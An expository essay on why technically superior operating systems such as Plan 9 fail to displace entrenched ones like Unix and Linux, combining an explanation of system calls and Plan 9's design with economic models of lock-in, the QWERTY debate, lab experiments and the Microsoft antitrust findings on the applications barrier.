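# Path dependence in computing infrastructure: why better operating systems fail to displace entrenched ones

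## What an operating system does, and how Plan 9 differed from Unix and Linux

An operating system, such as Windows, macOS, Android or Linux, is the software that manages a computer's hardware for the other programs on the machine. Only a few are widely used, and most of those have old designs. The designs of Linux, macOS and Android all go back to Unix, which Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie began in 1969 at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. Researchers have since built many systems intended as replacements, some with technical advantages, but most found hardly any users outside the groups that wrote them. Plan 9, which Bell Labs began in the late 1980s with Thompson among its authors, is a much-discussed example.

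Economists call an outcome path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events and not only on the merits of the options. Whether that describes Plan 9 depends on how good the system was and what switching to it would have required of people.

### How a program reads a file

Suppose a text editor on a Linux laptop opens a file called notes.txt. The editor is an application, a program that does some job for a person, and it cannot access the disk directly. Only the kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in the processor mode that allows control of the hardware. So the editor must send the kernel a request, called a system call, to open the file.

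To open the file, the editor puts the number for "open" (2 on ordinary Intel and AMD machines) into one of the processor's registers and the memory address of the file's name into another. It then executes an instruction that passes control to the kernel. The kernel looks up the name one directory at a time, checks that this user may read the file, and returns a small number, say 3, that identifies the open file. The editor then makes a second system call, "read", and supplies the 3, the address of some free memory and the number of bytes to read. If the contents are not already in memory, the kernel calls the disk's driver, the code that lets a kernel operate a particular piece of hardware. The driver issues commands in the format that this kind of disk accepts. The disk copies the data into memory and signals that it has finished, and the kernel passes the bytes to the editor.

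The numbers and registers in this account belong to the application binary interface (ABI), the exact conventions a compiled program uses to make requests of a kernel. These conventions are largely arbitrary, but the program and the kernel must follow the same ones. FreeBSD, another descendant of Unix, runs on the same processors as Linux and offers nearly the same calls, but it uses the number 3 for "read", while Linux uses 3 for "close". A program compiled for FreeBSD and run unaltered on Linux would close its file when it tried to read it.

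Someone who has a program's source code can recompile it for a new system and get the right system call numbers, provided the new system offers the same functions under the same names. Otherwise, a programmer has to port the program, which means changing it to suit the new system. Drivers are harder to port, since each depends on the internal conventions of one kernel. An excellent new kernel can therefore have no programs and support very little hardware.

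### From Unix to Linux

Unix spread through universities and computer makers in the 1970s and 1980s, and a standard, POSIX, eventually fixed the names and behaviour of its main functions. In 1991 Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, released Linux, a kernel he had written without using any Unix code. It followed Unix conventions, so many existing Unix programs needed little more than recompiling to run on it. These included the tools of the GNU project, a free replacement for Unix that still lacked a finished kernel. Linux therefore started with many programs and with people who already knew how to use them.

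Linux now runs most of the world's servers. In September 2026, W3Techs' *Usage of Linux as operating system broken down by content languages* (2026) put Linux at 62.5% of the websites whose operating system the survey could identify. The same firm's *Usage statistics and market shares of operating systems for websites* (2026) put the whole Unix family at 92.0% and Windows at 8.2%. Much of the gap between Linux and the Unix total is probably Linux too, on servers the survey could identify only as some kind of Unix. Even on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, more than two-thirds of customers' processor cores run Linux, according to Microsoft's *From open source to agentic systems* (2026).

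Linux is more widespread on phones, but Android uses only part of it. Android had 74% of global smartphone sales in the third quarter of 2026, against 21% for Apple's iOS and 5% for Huawei's HarmonyOS, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026). The Android Open Source Project describes Android's kernel as a long-term release of Linux with extra patches. But Android apps run on a separate layer made by Google, and an ordinary Linux desktop program won't run on a phone unmodified.

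The Linux Foundation's *Linux Runs All of the World's Fastest Supercomputers* (2017) reported that all 500 of the fastest supercomputers ran Linux. The June 2026 list by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) gives an operating system for 14 of the top 20 machines, and all 14 are varieties of Linux. One is Kylin OS, which runs on LineShine, the Shenzhen machine that ranked first in June and again in the November list from TOP500 (2026).

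Desktop and laptop computers are the exception, since most of them run Windows. An entrenched system, meaning the one that most users and programs in a market already depend on, can be a minor one in a related market.

### Plan 9's two central ideas

By the 1980s offices had replaced large shared computers with networks of personal workstations, each running its own copy of Unix. In *Plan 9 from Bell Labs*, Pike, Presotto and colleagues (1995) argued that Unix suited this arrangement badly because it was an old system designed for sharing one big machine, and its graphics and networking had been added late and fitted poorly. They wanted to build "a UNIX out of a lot of little systems", in which cheap terminals on desks would work with file servers and fast processors in a machine room as a single computer.

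Plan 9 made nearly every resource look like a file and used one protocol, 9P, to reach all of them. Unix already treated some devices as files. Plan 9 did the same for the mouse, the screen, running programs and the network. Each resource appears as a tree of directories and files, and 9P is the set of 17 messages for using such a tree. To read notes.txt on a file server, the client sends "walk" messages to go down the directories one level at a time, then "open", which checks permissions, then "read", which fetches bytes, and finally "clunk", which ends the use of the file. If the resource belongs to the local kernel, each step is a procedure call. If it is on another machine, a part of the kernel called the mount driver sends the same step over the network. The application makes the same system calls in both cases.

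Because Plan 9 presents devices and services as files, it needs fewer special calls and programs. A user sets a serial line to 1200 baud by writing the text "b1200" to that line's control file, whereas Unix needs a special system call with its own codes for each type of device. For FTP, then the usual way to download files, a small server presents the remote site as a directory, so users can fetch files with the ordinary copy command instead of a dedicated program. The command that lists running programs is 95 lines long because it just prints some files.

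The other idea is to give each process, or running program, a private name space, which is the set of file names it can use and what each name refers to. On the Unix of the time, all processes on a machine shared one name space, and normally only the administrator could rearrange it. A Plan 9 process can change its own. The "mount" call attaches a tree of files from a server, and "bind" makes an existing part of the tree also appear somewhere else. Several directories can share one name, so /bin holds the programs for the machine's type of processor, the shared scripts and the user's own tools. Each window gets a private /dev/mouse, and a program that reads it receives only the mouse movements meant for that window.

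MIT's *Plan 9*, a set of course notes, points out that this freedom makes even a full path name ambiguous, since /bin/cat may mean different things to different users. Only convention keeps file locations consistent, and nothing prevents a user from putting the network's files where the list of running programs should be and getting nonsense.

### Borrowing another machine's network

The two ideas work together in an example from Pike and colleagues. Helix is a central server with connections to several networks. A user's terminal has only one. On the terminal, the user types:

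```
import helix /net
```

The import command calls Helix over the network they share, starts a program there called exportfs, and mounts Helix's /net directory over the terminal's own. From then on, a program on the terminal that wants a web page from a distant machine goes through these steps, which a library function called dial carries out for it:

1. It writes the name of the machine and service into the file /net/cs, and reads back a numerical address and the name of a file to open, /net/tcp/clone.
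2. It opens that file, which reserves an unused connection, and reads the connection's number, say 4.
3. It writes "connect" and the address into the same file, and waits until the connection exists.
4. It opens /net/tcp/4/data, then reads and writes there to exchange data with the distant machine.

All these operations travel as 9P messages to Helix, where exportfs turns them into system calls to Helix's kernel, and Helix's hardware makes the connection. The program on the terminal doesn't need to be changed or recompiled. The terminal's other windows can still use its own network, because the import changed only one window's name space.

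On Unix, a program gets a network connection through the socket calls, a separate family of system calls that act on the local kernel. An Internet socket has no name in the file tree, so another machine has nothing to mount. The user has other options. An administrator can turn Helix into a router and change the terminal's routing table, but this requires privileges on both machines and normally affects every program on the terminal. The user can also run a proxy, a go-between program, on Helix. This takes one command in the remote-login tool SSH, but each application must then support the proxy's protocol or run under a wrapper that intercepts its network calls. Alternatively, the user can log in to Helix and work there.

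So Unix can do the task, and Plan 9's advantage is modest for a single task but grows with the number of tasks. For example, the command "import helix /proc" makes the programs running on Helix visible on the terminal, where a local debugger can examine them. Unix can do this too, but through a different mechanism, with its own protocol and permissions to set up.

### What "superior" can mean

One operating system might be better than another because it is simpler in design, faster, more secure, or more useful for getting work done. Plan 9 does much better on some of these measures than on others.

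The best argument for Plan 9 is its simplicity. It replaces many protocols with one, and its code is small. MIT counted about 182,000 lines in the main kernel, when Linux already had millions. That comparison somewhat overstates how much simpler Plan 9 was, because much of Linux consists of drivers for hardware that Plan 9 could not use.

Speed is a weak argument for Plan 9, and its designers hardly made it. Pike and colleagues timed a few basic operations, such as a trivial system call and a switch between two processes, on Plan 9 and on IRIX, a commercial Unix, using the same hardware and compiler. They described their results as "not spectacular" but competitive. Plan 9's compilers were fast: by MIT's figures, building the text editor Acme took one second with Plan 9's compiler and eight with gcc, the usual compiler on Linux. But the Plan 9 compiler was running on Linux in that test, so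 programmers could get the faster builds without changing operating systems.

Plan 9's security design looks good. The system has no all-powerful administrator account, and a single mechanism in 9P checks the identity of users for every service. A record of resisting attacks would be stronger evidence than the design alone, but Plan 9 has so few users that attackers have little reason to target it.

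Plan 9 was less useful to people who depended on Unix software. Pike and colleagues wrote that compatibility "was not a requirement", and about half the commands were new. Full-screen Unix programs of the day needed to move the cursor around the screen, which Plan 9's window system allowed only inside one emulator. Plan 9 could run some Unix software through a porting environment, but its designers called their emulation of the Unix standard "a backwater". None of this hurt the laboratory much. Its main file server served about 50 people, who could look up any file as it had stood on any earlier day, and the designers estimated that the whole arrangement cost about half as much as networked workstations. But an engineer elsewhere whose circuit simulator ran only on Unix would have had to give it up to get a cleaner system. Even inside Bell Labs, according to MIT, the dozen or so users in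 May 1990 mostly used Plan 9's windows to connect to Unix. The system was barely a year old then, so this doesn't show how people used it in later years.

People dispute whether Plan 9 was superior overall. Most of the arguments for it come from the people who built it, and nobody seems to have run a controlled comparison of ordinary users doing ordinary work on Plan 9 and Unix. Linux has also narrowed the gap since 1995. It now has file servers that run as ordinary programs and name spaces that differ from process to process. Container software, which packages applications to run in isolation, depends on these name spaces.

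### Installed base, network effects, switching costs and lock-in

A small example from Plan 9 helps to define the economic terms. Plan 9's designers wrote a protocol called IL to carry 9P messages across the Internet instead of using TCP, the standard protocol. Pike and colleagues reported that IL was smaller and faster than TCP on Plan 9. Plan 9's developers later retired IL. One reason, according to MIT, is that TCP "has all the installed base".

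An installed base is the users and machines already running a system, which for TCP meant practically the whole Internet. Its size matters because of network effects, which make a system more valuable to each user as more people use it. These effects can be direct, as when a protocol becomes more useful because more machines support it, or indirect, as when a larger number of users leads developers to write more programs. A switching cost is the money, time and lost work required for a user or organisation to change systems. Lock-in occurs when users stay with a system because each would lose more than they gain by leaving. Locked-in users are not necessarily making a mistake, since the switching costs for all users combined can exceed the combined benefits.

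Path dependence is not the only explanation for TCP's victory over IL. TCP had the installed base, but the MIT notes also attribute the decision to drop IL to its poor performance on slow or asymmetric links such as cable modems, where TCP was the better protocol. Because both causes favored TCP, we cannot tell from the outcome how much each contributed.

UTF-8, a way of storing text in any of the world's scripts, came from the same laboratory but, unlike Plan 9, was widely adopted. Thompson devised it, and he and Rob Pike converted Plan 9 to it over a weekend in September 1992. It is now the standard encoding on practically every system, including Linux and Windows. Good design doesn't fully explain its success, since other well-designed parts of Plan 9 did not catch on. UTF-8 was also unusually easy to switch to, because a plain English text file in the older ASCII encoding is already valid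 UTF-8 and didn't have to be converted.

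## How an early lead becomes permanent in economic models

TCP already had nearly all the users when Plan 9's designers wrote IL. In the 1980s, economists began modeling such contests to find out when a lead in users can settle the outcome by itself, and whether anyone is worse off as a result. Their answers differ, largely because the models are based on different assumptions about what users know and whether they can change their minds.

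### Arthur's model of two technologies

The economist Brian Arthur published the best-known model in 1989, after circulating a version in 1983. In it, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time in random order, choose A or B, and keep their choice for good. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for instance because experience with it leads to better versions.

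Suppose that each adopter values the technology they prefer at 12 and the other at 10, and gains 0.1 for every earlier adopter of whichever one they choose:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter who prefers A | 12 + 0.1 × users of A | 10 + 0.1 × users of B |
| Adopter who prefers B | 10 + 0.1 × users of A | 12 + 0.1 × users of B |

Someone who prefers B will still choose A if

10 + 0.1 × (users of A) > 12 + 0.1 × (users of B),

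which is the same as

(users of A) − (users of B) > 2 / 0.1 = 20.

People choose the technology they like less once its lead in adopters exceeds the strength of their preference divided by the benefit each earlier adopter adds. If this threshold is 20 for everyone, then at a lead of exactly 20 the two technologies are worth the same to someone who prefers the one that is behind, and we can assume that person follows their own taste. When A is 21 ahead, the next person chooses A whatever their taste. The lead is then 22, so the person after that has even more reason to choose A, and B never gets another user. The same happens in reverse if B gets 21 ahead. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats the lead as a random walk between two absorbing barriers, which are points the walk can't leave once it reaches them.

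Before the lead reaches 21, everyone follows their own taste, so each arrival is equally likely to move it up or down by one. If the lead is now d, its square after the next arrival will be either (d + 1)² or (d − 1)², which average d² + 1. The square of the lead therefore grows by one per arrival on average, so it takes an average of 441 arrivals to go from zero to 21² = 441. In a run of exactly that length, the winner would have 231 users and the loser 210 when the lead became permanent, so the market would still look almost evenly split.

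The waiting time depends heavily on the strength of the network effect. With a gain of 0.01 per earlier adopter instead of 0.1, the lead has to reach 201, which takes 40,401 arrivals on average. Buyers in many markets would have switched to a newer technology by then.

In the example so far, A and B are equally good on average, so society loses nothing whichever wins. But suppose that people who prefer A do so by 1, while people who prefer B do so by 3. If everyone used B, the average person would be better off by 1 than if everyone used A. A must now get 31 ahead to win, and B only 11. A random walk that starts at zero reaches A's barrier first with probability 11/42, so the technology that is worse on average wins about 26% of the time, even though every person made the best choice available on arrival.

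The result is also hard to undo. If A is 100 users ahead in the original example, even a person who prefers B gets 8 more from A, so a subsidy of 5 to B attracts nobody. The same subsidy at the start would have given B the whole market. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, contrasted this with technologies that become less attractive as they spread, such as hydroelectric power, which uses up the best dam sites first. With such technologies, a lead corrects itself, and an observer can predict the final market shares without knowing the order in which people arrive.

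Some of Arthur's assumptions matter a lot for operating systems. His adopters can't switch later, can't wait, and don't consider what others will choose after them. The gain each adopter gets from earlier adopters also grows without limit. If it levelled off at 1.5, it could never overcome a preference gap of 2, and both technologies would survive. Arthur noted that technologies can share a market when the gains level off.

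Arthur's model also starts both technologies at zero, whereas Plan 9 started about twenty years behind Unix. Arthur thought the most common real case was closer to Plan 9's situation than to his model. In that case, people adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and by the time those conditions change, users and supporting equipment have adapted to it. His examples included the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways. Plan 9's designers complained of a similar problem with Unix.

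### Expectations and compatibility

A person choosing a computer system has reason to care how many programs it will have in five years, and that depends on what other people will buy. In the model in Katz and Shapiro's *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), each buyer will pay an amount for the product itself plus an amount that rises with the number of users they expect it to have. Firms decide how much to sell given those expectations, and Katz and Shapiro looked for outcomes in which the expectations turn out to be correct.

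More than one outcome can be self-fulfilling. For example, 100 buyers might choose between two systems, X and Y, sold at the same price. To each buyer, X is worth 10 plus 0.1 for each expected user, and Y, the better system, is worth 15 plus 0.1 for each. If all the buyers expect everyone to choose X, they value X at 20 and Y at 15, so they buy X and their expectation comes true. If they all expect everyone to choose Y, they value Y at 25 and X at 10, so they buy Y instead. The products themselves don't determine which outcome occurs, so a firm's reputation or a well-timed announcement could decide it.

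Now suppose that X and Y can run each other's programs. The network then includes all 100 buyers whichever system they pick, so X is worth 20 and Y is worth 25. Expectations no longer matter and the better product wins. Katz and Shapiro found that total sales are highest when all the products are compatible, but that a firm with a large network or a strong reputation may prefer to stay incompatible even when buyers would gain from compatibility. Compatibility would mean giving up its advantage over rivals. A newcomer usually wants compatibility and can sometimes get it without the leader's help, as Linux did when Torvalds followed Unix conventions.

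### When nobody wants to move first

Excess inertia is the case in which users stay put although all of them together would gain by moving. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner analysed it in 1985 with a model in which users of an old system can move to a new one early or wait to see what others do. A laboratory version by Heggedal, Helland and Neset Joslin (2016), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, has convenient numbers. Two users each have a private value for the new system, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Their payoffs are:

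| What the two users do | What this user gets |
|---|---|
| Both stay on the old system | 7 |
| Both move to the new one | Own value + 2 |
| This user moves, the other stays | Own value |
| This user stays, the other moves | 5 |

In the first round, either user may move, and one who does can't go back. In the second, anyone who waited sees what the other did and then chooses.

Suppose both users have a value of 5.5, so that moving together would give each of them 7.5 instead of 7. If both know this, either can move first and expect the other to follow, because the other would get 7.5 by following and only 5 by staying behind. The same reasoning applies to larger groups in which everyone prefers a joint move. The last user would follow if all the others had moved, the second-to-last user knows that and would move too, and so on back to the first. In Farrell and Saloner's simplest model, full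 information therefore eliminates excess inertia.

The outcome changes when each user knows only their own value. A user with a value below 3 would never follow, because moving together would give them less than 5, so our user with 5.5 faces a 30% chance of ending up alone on the new system. Moving first is therefore worth 0.7 × 7.5 + 0.3 × 5.5 = 6.9 on average. In the model's equilibrium, only users with values above 6 go first, so there is a 40% chance that the other user will lead and ours can follow. Waiting is worth 0.4 × 7.5 + 0.6 × 7 = 7.2 on average, so our user waits. If both users have values of 5.5, neither moves, and each gets 7 instead of the 7.5 they would have had by moving together.

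This is rare with these numbers, because both values have to fall between 5 and 6, which is true of one pair in 100. When Heggedal and colleagues halved the payoff for a user stranded on the new system, the value a user needed to switch first rose from 6 to 7.3, and about five pairs in 100 should then get stuck. The model also produces the opposite mistake. A user with a value of 4 would prefer that both users stay on the old system, but will follow an enthusiast to the new one and end up with 6 instead of 7.

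Heggedal and colleagues tested the theory with students in Oslo, who played 1,913 games for money and never met the same partner twice. Students followed their partners almost exactly as the theory predicts. Among those who should have copied their partner, about 90% moved after the partner had moved, and more than 90% stayed after the partner had stayed. Students with values above 7 went first 92% of the time when moving alone still paid them more than staying. When being stranded cost more, they went first only 71% of the time, which is less often than the theory predicts.

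In one session of 20 students, the members of each pair could first send each other a free, non-binding message about what they intended to do. Pairs who wanted the same system then nearly always ended up on it together. Spulber, who writes on antitrust policy, argues more broadly that lock-in is rare and that consumers eliminate it when they coordinate. But he also says that network effects are confined at most to information and communications technology and some electronics, a group that includes operating systems. Two students can also agree much more easily than thousands of organisations with different needs.

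In the 1985 model, both users start on the old system and get the same chance to leave. Farrell and Saloner's *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) considers a transition that has to be gradual because some people already own the old technology. The earliest adopters of the new one suffer most from incompatibility, since they have hardly anyone to exchange work with. They have no reason to consider how their choice benefits later adopters, so a worthwhile change may not happen. A harmful change may also go ahead because newcomers have no reason to consider the loss to people left stranded on the old system, which Farrell and Saloner call excess momentum. They also found that a temporary price cut can keep a rival out permanently.

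### One user's decision to switch

A user's decision about whether to switch operating systems can illustrate the difference between excess inertia and sensible inertia. Leaving programs aside, the new system is worth 30 more to the user than the old one. The user needs 100 programs, each worth 0.5, but the new system has only 20 of them, so switching means losing 80 programs worth 40 in total. Switching also costs 25 in retraining, file conversion and lost work.

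The user stays, because the gain of 30 is less than 40 + 25 = 65. But if developers ported all 80 missing programs, the user would gain 30 − 25 = 5 by moving. The table shows the net result of moving, and adds a second case in which moving costs 35:

| | Moving costs 25 | Moving costs 35 |
|---|---|---|
| New system has 20 of the programs | −35 | −45 |
| New system has all 100 | +5 | −5 |

If moving costs 35, the user is right to stay even when every program is available. The new system is still better in the sense that someone with no old system would choose it, but not by enough to justify the move. An outsider who looked only at the first row would see users turning down a better system in both cases and couldn't tell which case was wasteful.

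The gain of 5 also leaves out the cost of porting. If each port costs 1,000 and all users need the same programs, the 80 ports cost 80,000, so 16,000 users would have to gain 5 each to cover it. With fewer users, staying is the right outcome for the group as well as for each member. With more, the group would gain by moving, so staying would be excess inertia. A user who would gain 5 with a full set of programs will move only if fewer than 10 are missing, so developers could port 60 of the 80 and still attract nobody.

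With only 20 programs available, the user would stay even if moving were free, since 30 is less than 40. *State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* (2026) gives a general version of this condition for a model with no switching costs. A worse standard that everybody uses can survive only if its network advantage is larger than its quality disadvantage. If network effects are weaker than that, the best standard is the only stable outcome.

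### The QWERTY keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), by the Stanford economic historian Paul David, made the QWERTY typewriter keyboard the most famous alleged case of lock-in. By the usual account, Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in the early 1870s to keep the typebars of his machine from jamming, a problem that later machines didn't have. David argued that touch-typing then fixed the layout in place. Typists learned QWERTY because most offices had QWERTY machines, offices bought QWERTY machines because most typists knew the layout, and it was much easier to change a machine than to retrain a typist. He wrote that the industry had moved "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

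This is a case of excess inertia only if there is a better keyboard. David's candidate was the layout that August Dvorak patented in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments from the Second World War as showing that the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. Arthur had mentioned reports that typists were 35% faster on Dvorak's keyboard.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They pointed out that Dvorak was the Navy's leading expert on such studies during the war and had a financial interest in his keyboard, and that the Navy report treated its QWERTY and Dvorak groups differently in calculating their progress. They gave more weight to a 1956 study that Earle Strong ran for the US government. Ten typists who retrained on the Dvorak layout needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain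 their old speed. When they continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists, the QWERTY group improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining wasn't worthwhile. Liebowitz and Margolis also found that makers of other keyboards had competed with QWERTY in public speed contests in the 1880s and 1890s, so early buyers had alternatives.

Dvorak's supporters accuse Strong of bias in turn, and ten typists per group is a small sample. But the burden of proof is on people who say the market settled on a worse layout, and their best evidence came from Dvorak himself. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, call the belief that QWERTY was less efficient than other possible designs a misconception. The Dvorak layout may well be a few percent faster, but that is probably too little to justify weeks of relearning for a trained typist. In the switching example,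 a QWERTY typist looks more like the user whose moving cost is 35.

Liebowitz and Margolis also objected to the way economists used the term path dependence. In a 1995 article they separated three degrees of it:

- In first-degree path dependence, history determines the outcome but nobody is worse off for it. Countries that drive on the left do about as well as countries that drive on the right.
- In second-degree path dependence, people made a reasonable choice with what they knew, and later learned that another would have been better. They regret the result, but couldn't have known at the time, and changing now may cost more than it gains.
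- In third-degree path dependence, a better outcome was both known and achievable, and people still ended up with the worse one.

Liebowitz and Margolis argued that only the third degree is a market failure, and they thought nobody had shown a convincing example of it. A critical essay on FindLaw uses a similarly strict definition of lock-in, which requires that better alternatives exist, people know of them, and "the costs of switching are not high". Liebowitz and Margolis made their case to a general audience in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), where they accepted the milder claim that some things are durable but found little new in it. Liebowitz later used similar arguments against the court ruling on Microsoft's monopoly.

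David replied that path dependence describes how a process unfolds, and that an outcome can depend on history whether or not it is inefficient. This answers the objection to the term, but not the one to his own claim that the industry had settled on the wrong system. Another reply is that the definition of the third degree excludes nearly everything, because it requires a better outcome to be both known and achievable at a profit, and somebody will usually have achieved such an outcome already. The main obstacles in Farrell and Saloner's models are that users don't know each other's preferences and can't all move at once. Whether a better outcome counts as achievable under those conditions depends on what it would have cost to bring the users together, which is hard to measure afterwards.

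Some theorists doubt that a stable but worse network is a problem. In *QWERTY is efficient*, Guimaraes and Pereira (2016) studied a model in which people choose between two networks and can switch only at different times. They found that if the worse network prevails, that result is efficient, and that people may even move to the better network when they shouldn't. One likely reason is that switching at different times splits users between the networks for a while, and the losses during that time can exceed the eventual gain.

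### Laboratory and field tests

Such questions are hard to settle from history because people disagree about which technology was better, but in a laboratory the experimenter can decide that. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan put 80 people in groups of four and had them choose repeatedly between two platforms, one of which paid better if everyone used it. For the first five of 15 periods, only one platform was available, usually the worse one. According to a 2010 summary from HKUST, Hossain's university, every market eventually tipped to the better platform. Even when that platform arrived late and charged a higher fee, it had 90% of the market after four periods. The passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) counts sixty such contests. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of lock-in lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets.

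Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with 108 students in Norway and got the same result until they changed one payoff. Each group had four players, two of each type, like two buyers and two sellers. Players did best when they shared a platform with the other type and had no competitor of their own type. In one version, everyone earned 9 if all four used the better platform and 7 if all four used the worse one. The researchers then raised the reward for being the only seller on the worse platform with both buyers, or the equivalent for a buyer, from 8 to 19. In theory this shouldn't have mattered, since a player who moved to the worse platform alone would still earn only 1.

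Raising the payoff greatly reduced the better platform's share. In the final round of contests in which the worse platform had come first, the better platform's average share in each market was between 83% and 98% with the original payoffs, but between 5% and 40% with the raised payoff. The head start also had some effect. With the raised payoff, players were 11 percentage points less likely to choose the better platform if the worse one had come first. With the original payoffs, the difference was 9 points, but the evidence for it was weaker.

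These markets failed to coordinate, but they weren't locked in. With the raised payoff, 27% of players changed platform from one period to the next, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. Heggedal and Helland say that these failures are not QWERTY outcomes. So neither experiment produced a market that settled on the worse platform and stayed there.

However, both experiments made lock-in unlikely. The players could see exactly what each platform would pay, there were only four of them, and they could change platform every period without retraining or converting anything. These conditions are close to the full-information case in which Farrell and Saloner's theory also predicts that users will move. The experiments are good evidence that a head start alone is often not enough to cause lock-in, but weak evidence about a user who faces a moving cost of 25 and is missing 80 programs. People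 may also stick with what they have for reasons that payoffs don't capture. *The Qwerty Phenomenon* argues that earlier studies rejected lock-in because they ignored this status quo bias, and that whoever reaches customers first can keep them almost regardless of quality.

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers asked students who used TikTok how much money they would need to give it up for four weeks. To make the question realistic, they told the students that some offers would be carried out. The average answer was $55 if everyone else kept using it, and $39 if other participants on campus were also being asked to stop. But the average user was willing to pay $24 to have TikTok switched off for all participants on campus, including themselves. For Instagram, the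 corresponding figures were $47, $37 and $6.

This is direct evidence that people can each have a good reason to use something they would collectively prefer to be without. But the students were choosing between a network and no network, and nobody offered them a better one. Much of the pressure on them came from fear of missing out on what their friends were doing. A programmer who stays with Linux because a circuit simulator runs on it has a different reason, and probably wouldn't pay to have Linux switched off for everyone.

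## Why a new system lacks programs and users at the same time

The maker of the circuit simulator could let that programmer leave Linux by porting the simulator to a better system. But the maker will first ask how many people use that system, and many potential users are waiting for programs like the simulator before they switch. This applications barrier arises because users want a system with many programs and developers write for systems with many users. The fullest account is in the *Findings of Fact* that Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued in 1999 in the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft.

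### The developer's choice

Porting a program costs about the same whether ten people or ten million end up using the result. Suppose that porting the simulator costs $400,000, that its maker earns $2,000 on each copy, and that one computer user in 1,000 buys it. Each user of the new system is then worth $2 to the maker on average, so the port pays for itself at

$400,000 / $2 = 200,000 users.

A simulator that costs $400,000 to port and earns $2,000 from one user in 1,000 would lose $360,000 on a new system with 20,000 users. On an old system with 50 million users, the same program would earn $100 million. Programs with wider appeal need fewer users to break even. A word processor that costs as much to port but earns $80 from one user in four would break even at 20,000 users. The maker of either program has to decide whether to port it before most of the users arrive, so the decision depends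 on how many it expects.

A vice-president at the games company Electronic Arts once told a Fortune writer that developers "will walk through the desert in their socks" to reach an installed base. Fortune's *Survey* (2008) compared that remark with a poll of 380 developers. Only 8% were writing for Windows Vista, then Microsoft's newest system, while 49% were still writing for Windows XP. XP had 73% of the market and Vista less than 15%. Vista's buyers lost little because Vista could run most XP programs, but users of an unrelated new system would have gone without those programs. Installed base doesn't fully explain what developers do, however, since Fortune also reported that programmers were turning to Mac OS and Linux, which had far fewer users than Windows.

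A small system does offer developers one advantage, which the District Court called the "first-mover incentive". Suppose that one user in 200 buys a circuit simulator, and that five makers share these customers equally on the old system. A maker who was alone on the new system could sell to every simulator buyer there. Each user would then be worth $10, and the port would break even at 40,000 users instead of 200,000. A second maker who took half of those customers would need 80,000 users to break even. A new system can therefore attract one program of each popular kind and then stall, and the court thought there was a strong chance that this would happen.

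### The user's choice

Someone who depends on several programs usually needs all of them. If each needed program is available on the new system with probability 0.95, the probability that a user who needs 20 programs finds every one is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If each user needs 20 programs, and each program independently has a 95% chance of being available on a new system, about 64% of users will lack at least one program they need. For 90% of users to have all 20, that chance would have to be about 99.5%.

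This calculation assumes that whether one of a user's programs is available doesn't affect the chance that the others are. Real gaps probably cluster. A new system might have everything a web developer uses and almost nothing for an architect. If each user's 20 programs were all present or all missing, 95% of users would find everything they need. With some clustering, the share would be between 36% and 95%. Some users will also accept a substitute for a missing program, or keep an old computer to run it.

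### How the two choices reinforce each other

Now suppose a million people would all prefer the new system if it had their 20 programs, but none will move without all 20. Developers support every program that would break even with the number of users they expect, and the programs' break-even points are spread evenly between almost zero and 500,000 users.

If developers expect 480,000 users, they support 96% of the programs. But only 44% of the million people then find all 20 of theirs, so 442,000 move. When the next version is due, developers drop the programs that no longer pay, and more users leave:

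| Users developers expect | Programs they support | Users who find all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 480,000 | 96% | 442,000 |
| 442,000 | 88% | 85,000 |
| 85,000 | 17% | Almost none |

If developers expect 490,000 users instead, they support 98% of the programs and 668,000 people move. With that many users, every program is worth supporting, so the rest of the million follow. The dividing line is about 482,000 expected users. A system that starts just below it has nearly all the programs, and everyone considers it better, but it still ends up with no users.

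The collapse is complete in the example because everyone has the same needs and the same patience. In a real market, some people need only three programs, and some will put up with a lot for a system they like. A failing system is therefore more likely to shrink to a loyal minority of users than to disappear.

### The evidence in the Microsoft case

The District Court described the same loop as an "intractable 'chicken-and-egg' problem". It measured the strength of the barrier by what Microsoft could get away with. Even if Microsoft kept the price of Windows well above the competitive level for a long time, the court found, the barrier would prevent a rival from attracting a significant number of its customers. The court's figures for the main systems of the late 1990s were:

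| System | Programs | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | More than 70,000 | More than 95% of the market for Intel-compatible PC systems |
| Mac OS | More than 12,000 | Outside that market; Microsoft's share would still exceed 80% with the Mac included |
| OS/2 Warp, at its peak | About 2,500 | 10% of the Intel-compatible market |
| BeOS | About 1,000 | About 750,000 |
| Linux | No count | 10 to 15 million, most of them running servers |

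IBM introduced OS/2 Warp in late 1994 and spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract developers and to imitate part of Windows. It gave up on developers in 1996 and kept the product for a niche, mainly banks. Although IBM owned the main rival to Windows, it also sold PCs, and in 1995 it calculated that its PC business would lose 70% to 90% of its sales volume if it didn't install Windows 95 on them.

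BeOS, from a small company called Be, was especially good at handling sound and video. Be advertised it as an addition to Windows, and nearly all of its users had both systems on the same machine, which started Windows unless they chose BeOS. Users didn't have to give up any Windows programs, but developers had little reason to write for BeOS because they could already reach the same people through Windows.

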